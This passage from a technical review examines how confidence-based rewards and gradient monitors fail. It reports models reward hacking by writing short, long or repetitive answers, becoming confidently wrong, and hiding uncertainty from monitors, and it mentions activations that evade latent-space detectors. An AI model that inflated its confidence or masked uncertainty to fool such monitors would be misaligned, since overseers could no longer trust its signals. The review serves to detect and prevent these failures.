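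One problem required adding up the proper divisors of 284 (those smaller than 284), then doing the same for the total. The model solved it at its most accurate point in training, with a self-certainty of 93.74. By the end of training, it calculated that 284 divided by 2 is 142 but left 142 off its list of divisors. It checked the incomplete list repeatedly and gave a wrong answer with a self-certainty of 101.60.

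Lu and colleagues constructed a small mathematical example to show how the same reward can first help and then harm. Suppose a model can begin a solution in three ways:

| First step | Result | Initial probability | Certainty of what follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| B | Wrong | 80% | 0 |
| C | Right | 19% | 1 |
| W | Wrong | 1% | 2 |

Training favours C over B because C leads to more confident text, so accuracy rises at first. But training favours W even more, so the probability of C peaks at about 52%, when B and W each have about 24%, and then falls towards zero as W replaces it. Average self-certainty keeps rising after the peak, so it does not show that accuracy has started to fall.

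The example is artificial and leaves out the penalty for moving away from the original model. It shows only that a confident error can be rare enough to go unnoticed at first and still become the most common answer by the end. A test at the start of training would have found that the reward was usually higher for the right answer than for its main competitor.

### How a model comes to shape its own reward

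When a model scores its own answers, each update changes both the answers and the scoring. *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (Tan, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) studied this mainly with rewards based on agreement, where an answer scores well if the model's other attempts reach the same result. Suppose five of eight attempts give the same wrong answer, two are right and one gives a different wrong answer. A majority rule rewards the five and gives nothing to the two right answers, so seven of the eight rewards are wrong. The update makes the shared error more common, and the next vote favours it more strongly.

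They measured how large the errors in the reward were, how closely the reward followed the model's own judgement, and whether it erred mostly by rewarding wrong answers or by failing to reward right ones. During training, the errors grew and shifted towards rewarding wrong answers. To test the effect of each factor, they added chosen kinds of error to correct rewards for arithmetic problems. For the same total amount of error, rewarding wrong answers did more harm than failing to reward right ones. A close link between the reward and the model's judgement helped when the majority was right and did harm when it was wrong. They reduced the problem by having several different models score the answers together.

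He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, describe the effect of such rewards as sharpening, which means that training strengthens whatever the model already prefers. If a share $p$ of its attempts gives the majority answer, and training fully optimised the current reward, the new share would be

$$p'=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p},$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for changing the model. With $\beta = 1$, a 60% majority grows to 80% and then to 92%. The formula doesn't include whether the answer is correct. Real updates move only part of the way, but in the same direction.

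To observe this on single problems, they trained a separate copy of a model on each of 25 problems, rewarding low uncertainty. In 22 cases, training only strengthened the model's original answer, right or wrong. In the other three, it changed whether the model's preferred answer was correct.

Higher accuracy is also weak evidence that the reward was informative. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained a model on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong, yet its accuracy on two other mathematics tests improved. The model presumably became more consistent, which helped on problems where it already leaned towards the right answer.

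Runs with 32 or 128 training problems stayed stable for 600 steps, while runs with 512 or more consistently ended with a high reward and poor accuracy. He and colleagues suggest that training on a small set changes the model only locally. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) finds a compatible result in a simplified model of such training, where learning on one problem affects the others. Collapse became likely above a critical number of problems, and a stronger link between problems lowered that number from 5,750 to 60. In the runs that collapsed, the reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell from 80% to 50%.

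### Three ways for the reward to fail

He and colleagues also compared five rewards on the same model and found that each reward's formula affected how the model failed.

The self-certainty and majority-voting rewards failed most slowly. Accuracy declined gradually and did not fully collapse within one pass through about 17,000 problems. Lu and colleagues saw accuracy fall to zero within one pass through a smaller set, so the timing depends heavily on the model and settings. He and colleagues tuned majority voting for stability, but it still collapsed at around 1,000 steps.

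A reward equal to the probability of the whole answer led to very short answers, because the model could score well by writing less. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so at 0.9 per token it is 0.35 for ten tokens and 0.00003 for a hundred.

Rewarding models for low average entropy led them to repeat themselves. Once a phrase has appeared several times, the next repetition is easy to predict, so more repetition lowers the average. Zhao and colleagues had seen an extreme case in which a small model ended up producing the same character for every prompt.

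In the short and repetitive answers, the output probabilities may have accurately reflected the model's certainty about each next token. But that certainty is weak evidence that the solution is correct. A gradient-based monitor that averages over the tokens of an answer has the same weakness.

### A stricter use of the same score

Lu and colleagues tried to prevent the collapse by changing how self-certainty becomes a reward. Their method, Selective Internal Feedback (SIF), sorts the tokens of each answer by self-certainty and takes averages at ten points along the ranking, from the most to the least certain tokens. One answer beats another if its average is higher at eight or more of the ten points. An answer earns a reward only if it beats at least three quarters of the others in its group. SIF ignores answers shorter than 550 tokens and skips groups in which every answer earns the same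 reward.

The table gives average accuracy over 12 mathematics and science tests. The Intuitor and Vigor figures come from the point in training with the best validation accuracy, but the SIF figures come from the end of training.

| Model | Before training | Intuitor | Vigor | SIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 24.68% | 24.91% | 21.60% | 26.17% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 24.02% | 34.48% | 34.88% | 39.19% |
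| Qwen3-1.7B | 39.18% | 43.46% | 41.90% | 45.29% |

Simpler changes to Intuitor did not prevent the decline. When only the two most certain answers in each group were rewarded, accuracy on MATH peaked at 75.89% and fell to 6.14% by the end. Discarding a random 40% of answers slowed the fall, but accuracy still ended at 15.14%. SIF probably does better because a few extremely confident passages can raise an answer's average but can't make it win at eight of the ten points. However, its reward still comes entirely from the model's confidence, so an answer that is confidently wrong throughout would win. The runs lasted 115 steps, too few to show that SIF avoids the collapse that He and colleagues saw much later with another reward.

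### Vigor, a reward based on the gradient norm

Wen, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Free RL for LLMs via Intrinsic Gradient-Norm Reward*, introduced Vigor, which rewards a model for answers that produce small gradients. The model writes eight answers to a problem. For each one, Vigor treats the model's own tokens as the correct labels, computes the average loss and takes the gradient with respect to all the weights. The score is

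$$S=-\sqrt{T}\;\Big\|\nabla_\theta\Big(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(y_t)\Big)\Big\|,$$

where $y_t$ is the token the model wrote at position $t$. Vigor then ranks the eight answers, gives the one with the smallest corrected norm a reward of 1 and the one with the largest a reward of $-1$, and spaces the others evenly between them.

As in GraN, a small norm counts as confidence, so saturation could raise the score.

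Vigor limits that shortcut in two ways. It does not pass gradients through the score, and it uses only the ranking within each group, so shrinking every norm by the same factor would not change the rewards. A developer who added the raw norm to the loss would have neither protection.

#### Gains in accuracy

Wen and colleagues trained two models on MATH. The table gives average accuracy on GSM8K, MATH500 and AMC, a set of 83 competition problems.

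| Reward | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 48.34% | 42.58% |
| Correct final answers | 59.17% | 67.14% |
| Self-certainty (Intuitor) | 57.10% | 66.46% |
| Small gradient norm (Vigor) | 59.14% | 69.77% |

Rewarding small gradients improved accuracy about as much as rewarding correct answers. The larger model's average on two programming tests also rose, from 9.69% to 40.42%. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, accuracy fell from 36.92% to 32.65% for the smaller model and from 47.21% to 43.09% for the larger. Rewarding the larger model for correct answers caused almost the same fall, so the gradient reward may not be the cause of that model's decline.

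The evidence that the gradient outperforms self-certainty is weaker than it appears in the table. When Wen and colleagues added the same ranking step to Intuitor, its average for the larger model rose to 67.96%, leaving a gap of 1.8 points. Most of that gap came from the 83 AMC problems, and Intuitor was slightly ahead on GSM8K.

A version of Vigor that used only the last layer's gradient reached 69.53%, almost the same as the full version. Since the norm of that gradient can be computed without backpropagation, this result fits Igoe and colleagues' argument that there are easier ways to get the information in gradient scores.

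#### Longer answers as a way to shrink the gradient

The factor $\sqrt{T}$ in the score corrects for the length of the answer. The gradient of the average loss is an average of contributions from all the tokens, and these partly cancel. They cancel more in longer answers, so the norm falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{T}$. Wen and colleagues measured an average norm of about 180 for answers of 250 tokens and about 90 for answers of 1,000 tokens. Multiplying by $\sqrt{T}$ made the values almost equal.

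Without the correction, the smaller model's answers kept getting longer, and its accuracy fell to 0.08% on GSM8K and to zero on both programming tests. The larger model lost only about 1.5 points in mathematics. This is the most direct evidence that training on a gradient norm can reward something other than correctness. The shortcut required neither saturation nor any distortion of the gradient; the norm was measured accurately but fell for a reason unrelated to the model's knowledge.

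The same damaged model still scored 60.40% on MATH500, up from 54.80% before training, so it can't have lost its mathematical ability in general. More likely, it had learned a way of answering that ruined its results on some tests but not others.

#### A weaker link between the norm and correctness

Wen and colleagues also checked whether answers with smaller gradients were more often right during training. At step 10, the smaller model's accuracy was 70.5% for the best-ranked answers and 52.7% for the worst, a gap of 17.8 points. By step 20, the gap had halved to 8.9 points, though accuracy still fell with each lower rank. They interpreted the narrowing as a normal result of the model's improvement.

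That explanation is incomplete, because average accuracy over the eight ranks rose only from about 64% to 68%, so many answers were still wrong. Sharpening could also explain the narrower gap. If the eight answers to a problem become more alike, they tend to be all right or all wrong, and ranking them can't separate right answers from wrong ones. The norm might also have become a worse guide to correctness. The accuracy of each rank doesn't show which of these happened, and the check covered only the first 20 of 156 steps.

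In a longer run of 198 steps with the larger model, Vigor's accuracy stayed stable while Intuitor's declined. Wen and colleagues suggest that a gradient over many parameters is harder to exploit than a score based on the next-token probabilities. But the last-layer version also succeeded, which counts against this explanation because that gradient depends only on the final features and the output.

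Lu and colleagues ran Vigor independently and found it less stable. Its accuracy on the training batches fell from 73.24% in the middle of training to 65.43% at the end, a much smaller decline than Intuitor's, from 68.55% to 24.61%. For Llama, even Vigor's best version was three points less accurate than the untrained model.

### Hidden uncertainty or lost competence

The two Intuitor runs in which accuracy fell to zero meet the definition of hidden uncertainty, with self-certainty as the monitor. The match is imperfect because Lu and colleagues measured self-certainty on training problems and accuracy on held-out ones, but accuracy on the training problems also declined.

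These models had also lost competence. One went from solving nearly three quarters of the held-out problems to solving none. The monitor failed to detect this decline, which is worse than failing to detect ignorance that was there from the start. A better threshold would not help with that model, because it gave no right answers for a score to rank above the wrong ones.

Hidden uncertainty can also appear with little loss of competence. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) studied a model trained repeatedly on its own output, without a confidence reward. The model became more confident but kept most of its knowledge, and any change in AUROC was too small to distinguish from chance. Average precision, which gives more weight to the most confident answers, fell from 0.782 to 0.741, so the answers the model was surest of contained more mistakes. Expected calibration error barely changed because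 average confidence started at 0.963 and had little room to rise. A developer who looked only at AUROC and calibration error would have missed the increase in confident mistakes.

Reinforcement learning can make language models overconfident even without a reward for confidence. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found that training on ordinary rewards made a language model overconfident, while supervised training gave better calibration. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) attributes the problem to rewards that don't penalise guessing, and adds a reward for calibrated probabilities. An experiment therefore needs a comparison model rewarded for correct answers to show that a confidence reward caused the overconfidence. The complete collapses are easier to attribute to the confidence reward, because rewarding correct answers under similar settings did not produce them.

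Results are similarly mixed for detectors that read a model's internal activations. *Obfuscated Activations Bypass LLM Latent-Space Defenses* (Bailey, Serrano and colleagues, 2026) reports that some detectors became ineffective while others were more robust, and that evading detection could reduce the model's performance.

The Vigor results show that training on a gradient norm can accompany large gains in accuracy, but can fail badly if the norm depends on length. They don't show whether the successful models hid any uncertainty, because Wen and colleagues reported how accuracy varied with an answer's rank but not how the norms changed. If the norms fell further than the gain in accuracy justified, a monitor with a fixed threshold would have accepted more wrong answers even if the ranking stayed correct. Checking this would require measuring the norms on the same held-out questions before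 and after training, and the share of right answers at each level of the norm.

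## How can masked gradients be told apart from well-founded confidence?

A small gradient can mean that a model's answer is well supported, or that the gradient no longer shows how the output behaves. People who test adversarial defences face the same ambiguity when an attack fails: the network may be robust, or the attack may have had no useful gradient to follow. Several of their checks can be adapted to confidence monitors.

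### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed five signs that a defence masks its gradients. Each is a result that should not occur if the gradients are useful.

An attack with many gradient steps should do at least as well as an attack with one. If the one-step attack does better, the many-step attack has probably become stuck.

An attacker who can see inside a network should do at least as well as one who can't, because they can use all the same methods and more. Attacks prepared on another network, or based only on output scores, should therefore be no stronger than attacks that use the network's internals. SOAR's first version failed this check badly.

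Random search should not find adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the permitted limit.

An attack that is allowed to change an image without limit should always succeed, because it could replace the image with one from another class. One ballot classifier failed this check because it seemed to keep 64% accuracy under such an attack.

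Finally, raising the limit should raise the attack's success rate, because every change allowed before is still allowed. Mahmood and colleagues found that this did not hold consistently for another of their ballot classifiers.

Researchers still use these signs to argue that a defence is sound. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) cites as evidence the fact that Square, the only attack in AutoAttack that uses no gradients, was the weakest. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) compares PGD with SPSA, which estimates gradients from output values. SPSA was weaker than PGD on all but one type of model, and the paper concludes that only that type masks its gradients. But each gradient estimate used only 16 or 32 samples, which may be why SPSA was weak.

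### A defence that passed the checklist

Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) confirmed this by examining parametric noise injection, a defence that adds random noise to a network's weights or activations and learns how much to add. Its designers had reported none of the five signs.

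Popovic and colleagues trained a 50-layer image classifier on adversarial examples, with and without the noise. When the PGD attack could change each pixel value by up to 4 of 255 levels, accuracy was 50.94% without noise and 60.60% with one version of it. When the attack averaged each gradient over 25 random draws, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50%, so the noise had made the network less robust. The same happened with all 16 noisy networks they tested, including six based on a transformer.

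The checklist probably missed this because the noise weakened the attacks without changing their order of strength. On the same noisy network, the one-step attack left accuracy at 71.24%, so PGD was still the stronger attack, as it should be. Popovic and colleagues recommend adding averaged attacks to the checklist, but warn that even this may not catch every case.

### Automatic checks and planted failures

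*Indicators of Attack Failure* (Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues, 2021) turns such checks into six automatic warnings. One appears when an input gradient is exactly zero or can't be computed. Another appears when 100 tiny random changes to the input shift the loss by 10% or more on average, which suggests the gradient is too erratic to follow. The other four flag faults in the attack, such as stopping while the loss is still improving.

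The zero-gradient warning appeared for defensive distillation, the early defence with saturated outputs. Attacking the logits instead cut accuracy from 95% to 1%. Two networks with sound evaluations triggered no warnings. Pintor and colleagues caution that a test without warnings does not rule out a stronger attack.

A more direct check is to plant a failure and see whether the attack finds it. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) introduced this test, which exposed the weak evaluation of "Ensemble everything everywhere". To plant an adversarial example near an image, the tester makes some copies with small changes and others with the largest changes permitted, then retrains the model's last layer to put the second group in a different class. An attack passes if it finds a planted example for at least 95% of images.

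The original attacks on 11 of 13 published defences failed this test, which checks whether an attack can find a planted example. One attack found it only 4% of the time. After Zimmermann and colleagues fixed an error in the attack's code and gave it more steps, it succeeded every time, and the defence's measured accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less.

If a defence includes a detector, the attack must find planted examples that the detector accepts and, separately, planted examples that it rejects. Otherwise, an attack that ignores the detector could pass when the detector rarely rejects anything.

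The test passed two flawed evaluations. In one, random guessing found the planted examples more than 75% of the time, so the test was too easy. In the other, the attack used the network's predicted class instead of the correct one. The test can't detect that mistake because the retrained network is built to classify its original images correctly. Many deployed confidence monitors make the same substitution because they don't have the correct label.

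### Measuring the degree of masking

The checklist gives a yes or no for each sign. Gomes (2022), in *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, looked for measures that would also show how severe the masking is. The study used 25 networks of two standard designs, trained on CIFAR-10. Gomes judged six to be masked, based on signs from the checklist and large gaps between accuracy under one-step attacks and accuracy under stronger ones. The table gives the range of each measure.

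| Measure | 6 masked networks | 16 other defended networks | 3 undefended networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity of one-step and ten-step changes | 0.07–0.48 | 0.58–0.79 | 0.06–0.29 |
| Cosine similarity of successive PGD changes | 0.06–0.31 | 0.43–0.68 | 0.04–0.17 |
| Relative error of the gradient's straight-line prediction | 2.0–11.3 | 0.1–1.1 | 3.9–5.4 |
| Average input-gradient norm | 0.02–0.74 | 0.01–0.05 | 0.07–0.25 |
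| Cosine similarity to the gradient at the nearest class boundary | 0.14–0.79 | 0.51–0.91 | 0.34–0.78 |

The top three measures completely separated the masked networks from the other defended ones. Gomes preferred the two based on attack directions because they were most closely related to the gap between weak and strong attacks. This reasoning is partly circular, since Gomes had used a similar gap to decide which networks were masked. The gradient norm overlapped between the groups, and the comparison with the nearest boundary performed worst.

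Undefended networks also had low cosine similarities, even though they had no false robustness. A low value therefore shows that the gradient is a poor guide, but not that training against a monitor caused this. Gomes also notes that the values depend on the network's design. For a monitor, the useful comparison is with the same network's value before that training.

Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that masking can depend on chance. TRADES is a widely used form of adversarial training that rewards a network for giving similar outputs on an image and its altered version. Two runs differed only in their random seed:

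| Run | Accuracy, ten-step PGD | Accuracy, Square | Accuracy, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The masked run looked better under PGD, the attack used to choose between versions of the network during training. Seven of ten runs with these settings were masked, so checking one run would not have been enough.

To detect the problem during training, Li and colleagues used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC):

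$$\text{FOSC}(x^k)=\max_{\delta\in S}\big\langle x+\delta-x^k,\;\nabla_x\ell(x^k)\big\rangle .$$

Here $x^k$ is the image after $k$ attack steps and $S$ is the set of permitted changes. FOSC is the largest further rise in the loss within $S$, as predicted from the gradient at $x^k$. A value near zero means that following the gradient can't raise the loss much further, while a large value means the attack stopped too early or is oscillating on a rough loss surface. In the masked run, FOSC changed sharply within a single epoch while accuracy under PGD barely moved.

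However, FOSC can't detect vanishing gradients. If the cat classifier rounds its inputs, the gradient is zero and so is FOSC, even though the attack never moved. *Auto-ART* uses FOSC to screen networks before running expensive attacks, and reports that 92% of the cases it flagged were masked. That figure doesn't show how many masked networks the screen missed.

### Checking a monitor's gradient

The most basic check for a confidence monitor is to make the small change that the gradient describes and measure what happens. For a direction $v$ and a step $\eta$, the gradient's prediction $v^\top\nabla_x\ell$ should be close to

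$$\frac{\ell(x+\eta v)-\ell(x-\eta v)}{2\eta}.$$

The measured slope depends on the size of the step. The wavy cat classifier, with logit $u-0.1\sin(20(u-2))$, had a slope of $-1$ at the cat picture although the logit generally rises with $u$. A step of 0.01 in $u$ gives a slope of $-0.99$, which agrees with the gradient. A step of 0.1 gives 0.09, and a step of 0.5 gives 1.11. Testing with a very small step can reveal a software error, but not a gradient that is correct at one point and misleading everywhere around it. Testers should therefore use several step sizes, up to the largest change they expect the gradient to describe.

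The check's usefulness also depends on the direction tested. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence that passes images through learned filters, offers this check as evidence that its gradients are sound. It tested ten random directions per image and found a median mismatch of 0.005 to 0.008. But the median gradient norm was 1.67, and in a space with many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to the gradient. If the images had the usual 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, even a perfect gradient would predict a slope of only about $1.67/\sqrt{150{,}528}=0.004$ in a typical random direction. The mismatch was at least that large, so it couldn't show whether the gradient was useful. Testing along the gradient itself would have given a predicted slope of 1.67, which is much easier to check.

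For a monitor that uses parameter gradients, the tester would change the weights instead of the input. The change to each layer should be proportional to the size of that layer's weights, because rescaling the layers alters the effect of a change of fixed size.

A second check compares gradients at nearby points. Andriushchenko and Flammarion found that agreement between nearby gradients fell sharply when single-step training failed, and *SORA* describes a similar measure, PertAlign, that reuses gradients already computed during training. For a language model, a tester could compare the gradients for several wordings of the same question. If the comparison uses cosine similarity, the tester must also track the gradients' size, which cosine similarity ignores. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* (2026) records how both the direction and size of the gradient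 change during attacks on models trained with reinforcement learning.

Repeated sampling can test a language model's confidence without using gradients. If the model gives five different answers to one question while the monitor reports high confidence, the monitor is probably wrong. Agreement among the answers is weaker evidence that the confidence is well-founded, because a model can repeat the same mistake. Comparing answers from separately trained models is a better test, provided that developers did not train them against the same monitor. Even then, the models may share errors from similar training data.

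Testers could also plant failures here by mixing questions about invented people, whom the model can't know about, with questions it has answered correctly many times. The monitor should report low confidence on the first kind and high confidence on the second. Both kinds are necessary, since a monitor that always reported low confidence would pass a test made only of unanswerable questions. The questions must be new each time, or training may teach the model to recognise them.

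### Accuracy at the same score

The test for hidden uncertainty measures how often the model is right, which none of these checks does. The tester divides the monitor's scores into fixed bands, then compares the model's accuracy within each band before and after training, using fresh questions with known answers.

In this invented example, the average score is 0.3 in the low band, 0.6 in the medium band and 0.9 in the high band, where a higher score means more confidence.

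| Band | Questions before | Accuracy before | Questions after | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 40% | 100 | 34% |
| Medium | 400 | 70% | 300 | 60% |
| High | 300 | 90% | 600 | 76% |
| All | 1,000 | 67% | 1,000 | 67% |

The average score rises from 0.60 to 0.75, yet accuracy falls in every band and stays the same overall. This can happen even if no answers change. Suppose 200 questions with 43% accuracy move from the low band to the medium band, and 300 with 62% accuracy move from medium to high. The first group's accuracy is above the low band's average and below the medium band's, so its move lowers both. The second group's accuracy is below the high band's average, so its move lowers that band too.

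If the higher scores had been well founded, accuracy within each band would have stayed at 40%, 70% and 90%, and overall accuracy would have risen to 79%. Instead, a system that accepts every answer in the high band now accepts 144 wrong answers, up from 30.

The number of questions needed depends mostly on the size of the fall. To have an 80% chance of noticing a fall from $p_1$ to $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, a band needs about

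$$n=7.85\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

answers before training and as many after it. The last column below gives the size of the whole test if the questions divide between bands as in the example.

| Fall within a band | Answers needed in the band | Questions in the whole test |
|---|---|---|
| High, 90% to 76% | 110 | 370 |
| High, 90% to 85% | 680 | 2,300 |
| High, 90% to 89% | 14,700 | 49,000 |
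| Medium, 70% to 60% | 350 | 1,200 |
| Low, 40% to 34% | 1,010 | 10,000 |

With 1,000 questions, the tester would almost certainly notice the fall in the high band but could easily miss the one in the low band, which has only 100 questions left after training. The formula treats the answers from before and after training as separate samples. Asking both versions of the model the same questions usually makes the comparison more precise, because many of the answers will be the same. But checking three bands raises the risk of at least one false alarm to about 14%, and correcting for that takes about a third more questions.

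### A smooth but overconfident model

Most of these tests can't detect a model that is equally overconfident everywhere and has accurate gradients. For example, doubling the cat classifier's weights raised its confidence from 0.88 to 0.98 without changing any of its answers.

After the classifier's weights are doubled, the measured slope still agrees with the gradient to within 1% for a step of 0.1, and nearby input gradients still lie along the same line. The five warning signs don't appear, because the class boundary hasn't moved and attacks can still follow the gradient to it. Sampling is more misleading, because two answers drawn from the classifier's own probabilities now agree 96% of the time, up from 79%. Even AUROC, which uses the correct answers, doesn't change, because doubling the weights leaves the pictures in the same order of confidence.

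Comparing the classifier with its earlier version shows that confidence rose while every answer stayed the same, but not which confidence level was right, since the original might have been underconfident. An ensemble trained without the monitor could also give a different confidence level from the new version, but the tester would still have to decide which to believe.

Suppose the classifier reports a confidence of 0.98 on each of 1,000 pictures. Whether 980 or 880 of its answers are right depends on what the pictures show. The classifier's outputs, gradients and samples are the same in both cases, so any test based only on them must give the same result.

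Labels can settle this case quickly because the gap is large. A tester could check 35 answers and treat three or more mistakes as a warning. The warning would appear about 81% of the time if the true accuracy were 88%, but only about 3% of the time if it were 98%. The labelled pictures have to resemble those the classifier will be used on, because its accuracy at the same stated confidence may differ on other kinds of picture.

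## Which training choices keep the confidence signal informative?

Developers can make hidden uncertainty less likely to arise by computing the confidence signal from something the model can't change, rewarding accurate confidence instead of high confidence, or putting less training pressure on the signal. If training still produces hidden uncertainty, labelled questions can reveal it.

### Taking the signal out of the model's control

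Single-step adversarial training failed because the network's own gradient determined how hard its training examples were. Tramèr and colleagues removed part of that influence with ensemble adversarial training. For each batch of images, they made the adversarial examples with either the network being trained or one of several fixed networks that had already been trained. Changes in the gradients of the network being trained don't affect how hard the examples from a fixed network are, so it can lower its loss on those examples only by classifying them better.

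Versions of Inception v3 were trained on ImageNet with two or three fixed networks. Each version was then attacked with examples prepared on networks not used in training, and its error under the most damaging attack was recorded. Every attack could change each colour value by up to 16 of 256 levels.

| Source of training examples | Error, no attack | Error, one-step attack on own gradient | Worst error, attacks from unseen networks |
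|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial examples | 22.0% | 69.6% | 51.2% |
| The network itself | 22.0% | 26.6% | 40.8% |
| Itself and two fixed networks | 23.6% | 30.0% | 34.0% |
| Itself and three fixed networks | 24.2% | 43.3% | 33.4% |

The ensemble-trained networks withstood outside attacks better than the network trained only on its own examples, even though that network looked the most robust when judged by its own gradients. The ensemble-trained networks' gradients were also less misleading. The one-step attack's loss, as a share of the multi-step attack's, rose from 7% to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three, close to the ordinary network's 19%. Multi-step attacks using the ensemble-trained networks' own gradients still succeeded about as often as before.

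The resistance to outside attacks did not last. The best ensemble-trained network, an Inception ResNet v2, had an error rate of at most 27.0% in the original tests. In *Evading Defenses to Transferable Adversarial Examples by Translation-Invariant Attacks*, Dong, Pang and colleagues (2019) observed that defended networks rely on different regions of an image than ordinary networks do, so an example tailored to an ordinary network may have little effect on a defended one. They made their examples less specific by averaging the attack's gradient over slightly shifted copies of the image. When they prepared examples on four ordinary networks, this raised an existing attack's success rate against the same defended network from 45.9% to 78.0%. Tramèr and colleagues later added to their paper that a 2020 attack had cut the network's accuracy to 22%.

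The choice of outside network also matters. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) reports that robust networks resist adversarial examples prepared on ordinary networks but are vulnerable to those prepared on other robust networks. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) argues that researchers had tested such attacks mainly on weak defences, and that the conclusions from those tests do not hold for stronger ones.

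### Computing the monitor on a frozen model

A developer could compute a confidence monitor's gradients on a frozen copy of the model. The trained model could then no longer improve its score by inflating its logits, rescaling its layers or adding ignored features, because the monitor would not use the weights these changes affect.

If the monitor used a frozen copy of the model, it would measure the frozen copy's uncertainty. If the trained model learned the capital of a small country, the frozen copy would still be unsure of it, and the monitor could reject a well-founded answer. It could also accept a wrong answer that the frozen copy strongly favoured, even if the trained model had since learned evidence against it.

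Suppose a frozen cat classifier with weights $(1,-1)$ scores the answers of a second classifier that is still in training. For the picture $(3,1)$, the frozen classifier's parameter-gradient norm is 0.38 if the label is "cat" and 2.79 if it is "dog". Penalising that norm pushes the second classifier towards "cat" even if the picture shows a dog. Ensemble adversarial training avoids this because it trains towards the correct labels and uses the fixed networks only to supply hard examples.

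Some monitors, such as last-layer GradNorm, don't use the trained model's answer as a label. For an image classifier, a GradNorm score computed on a frozen copy of the model would depend only on the image, so training could neither distort the score nor improve it. A language model can affect the score more because it writes the text that the frozen copy scores. Intuitor's frozen scorer failed in this way when the model appended a problem it had already solved. Periodically updating the frozen copy would keep its knowledge closer to the trained model's, but would also carry over any distortion in the trained model's weights.

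### Rewarding accurate confidence

Another remedy is to leave the model in control of its confidence but stop rewarding exaggeration. A scoring rule assigns a penalty to a stated probability once the outcome is known. The rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the lowest expected penalty. The Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), is proper. If a model states $q$ and is right with probability $p$, its expected score is

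$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p).$$

The last term doesn't depend on $q$, and the squared term is zero only when $q=p$. For $p=0.7$, stating 0.99 instead of 0.7 raises the expected penalty from 0.210 to 0.294, as it did for the gradient penalty that used true labels. A penalty equal to the unsquared gap would reward overconfidence, because the same change would lower the expected penalty from 0.420 to 0.304.

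*Beyond Binary Rewards* describes a method in which a language model writes an answer and a confidence level. Its reward is 1 for a correct answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score. If the confidence is accurate, the expected reward is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. This rises with $p$, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. The experiment used a 7-billion-parameter model and HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several passages. The researchers removed some of the relevant passages to make certain questions harder.

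| Source of confidence | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Model rewarded for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Same model's answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Separate classifier judging the same model | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Model rewarded for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 |

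The calibration reward reduced accuracy by less than one point and also improved calibration on questions unlike those in training. The separate classifier, trained on labelled answers, did nearly as well on HotpotQA. It could not influence the answers it evaluated, but it required training and running a second large model.

The answer probability is closest to what a gradient monitor measures. It ranked HotpotQA answers slightly better than the calibrated model's stated confidence did (AUROC 0.72 against 0.69), although it was far too high on average. According to the paper, the model usually settles on an answer while reasoning, so its probabilities are already high when it writes the answer. The calibration reward applies only to the confidence the model states. The study didn't test whether the reward also corrected the answer probabilities, and it didn't measure gradients.

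*ConfTuner* (2025) applies the Brier score to the probabilities a model gives to each confidence level from 0 to 100, which also trains only its stated confidence. Two methods for tasks with fixed answer options train the answer probabilities instead. In *SanSi* (2026), the model samples an option, and its reward is 1 if the option is right or 0 if it is wrong, minus the probability the model gave it. A right answer with a probability of 0.98 therefore receives 0.02, and a wrong one receives −0.98. An option's average reward is zero when its probability matches how often it is right. On average, training on this reward reduces the Brier score.

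In three runs, *SanSi*'s reward gave calibration errors of 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064, compared with 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 for supervised training. Accuracy differed by less than one point in each run. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) derives the same link to the Brier score but favours minimising the score directly when the correct option is known, because this avoids sampling noise. Calibrating the output probabilities should reduce the incentive for saturation, but would not stop a model from enlarging features that don't affect its outputs.

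### How calibration rewards can fail

A proper scoring rule can still encourage a model to give up on hard questions. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, analysed when this happens. If the Brier score has weight $k$ in the reward, a model with accurate confidence expects

$$p-k\,p(1-p).$$

With $k=2$, this is $p(2p-1)$, which is negative whenever $p$ is below one half. A wrong answer stated with zero confidence earns 0, so the model does better by giving up on any question it has less than an even chance of answering correctly. With $k=1$ or less, giving up never earns more than the model's best answer.

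Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B with different rewards on a similar version of HotpotQA. The logarithmic score in the table is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigned to the actual outcome.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
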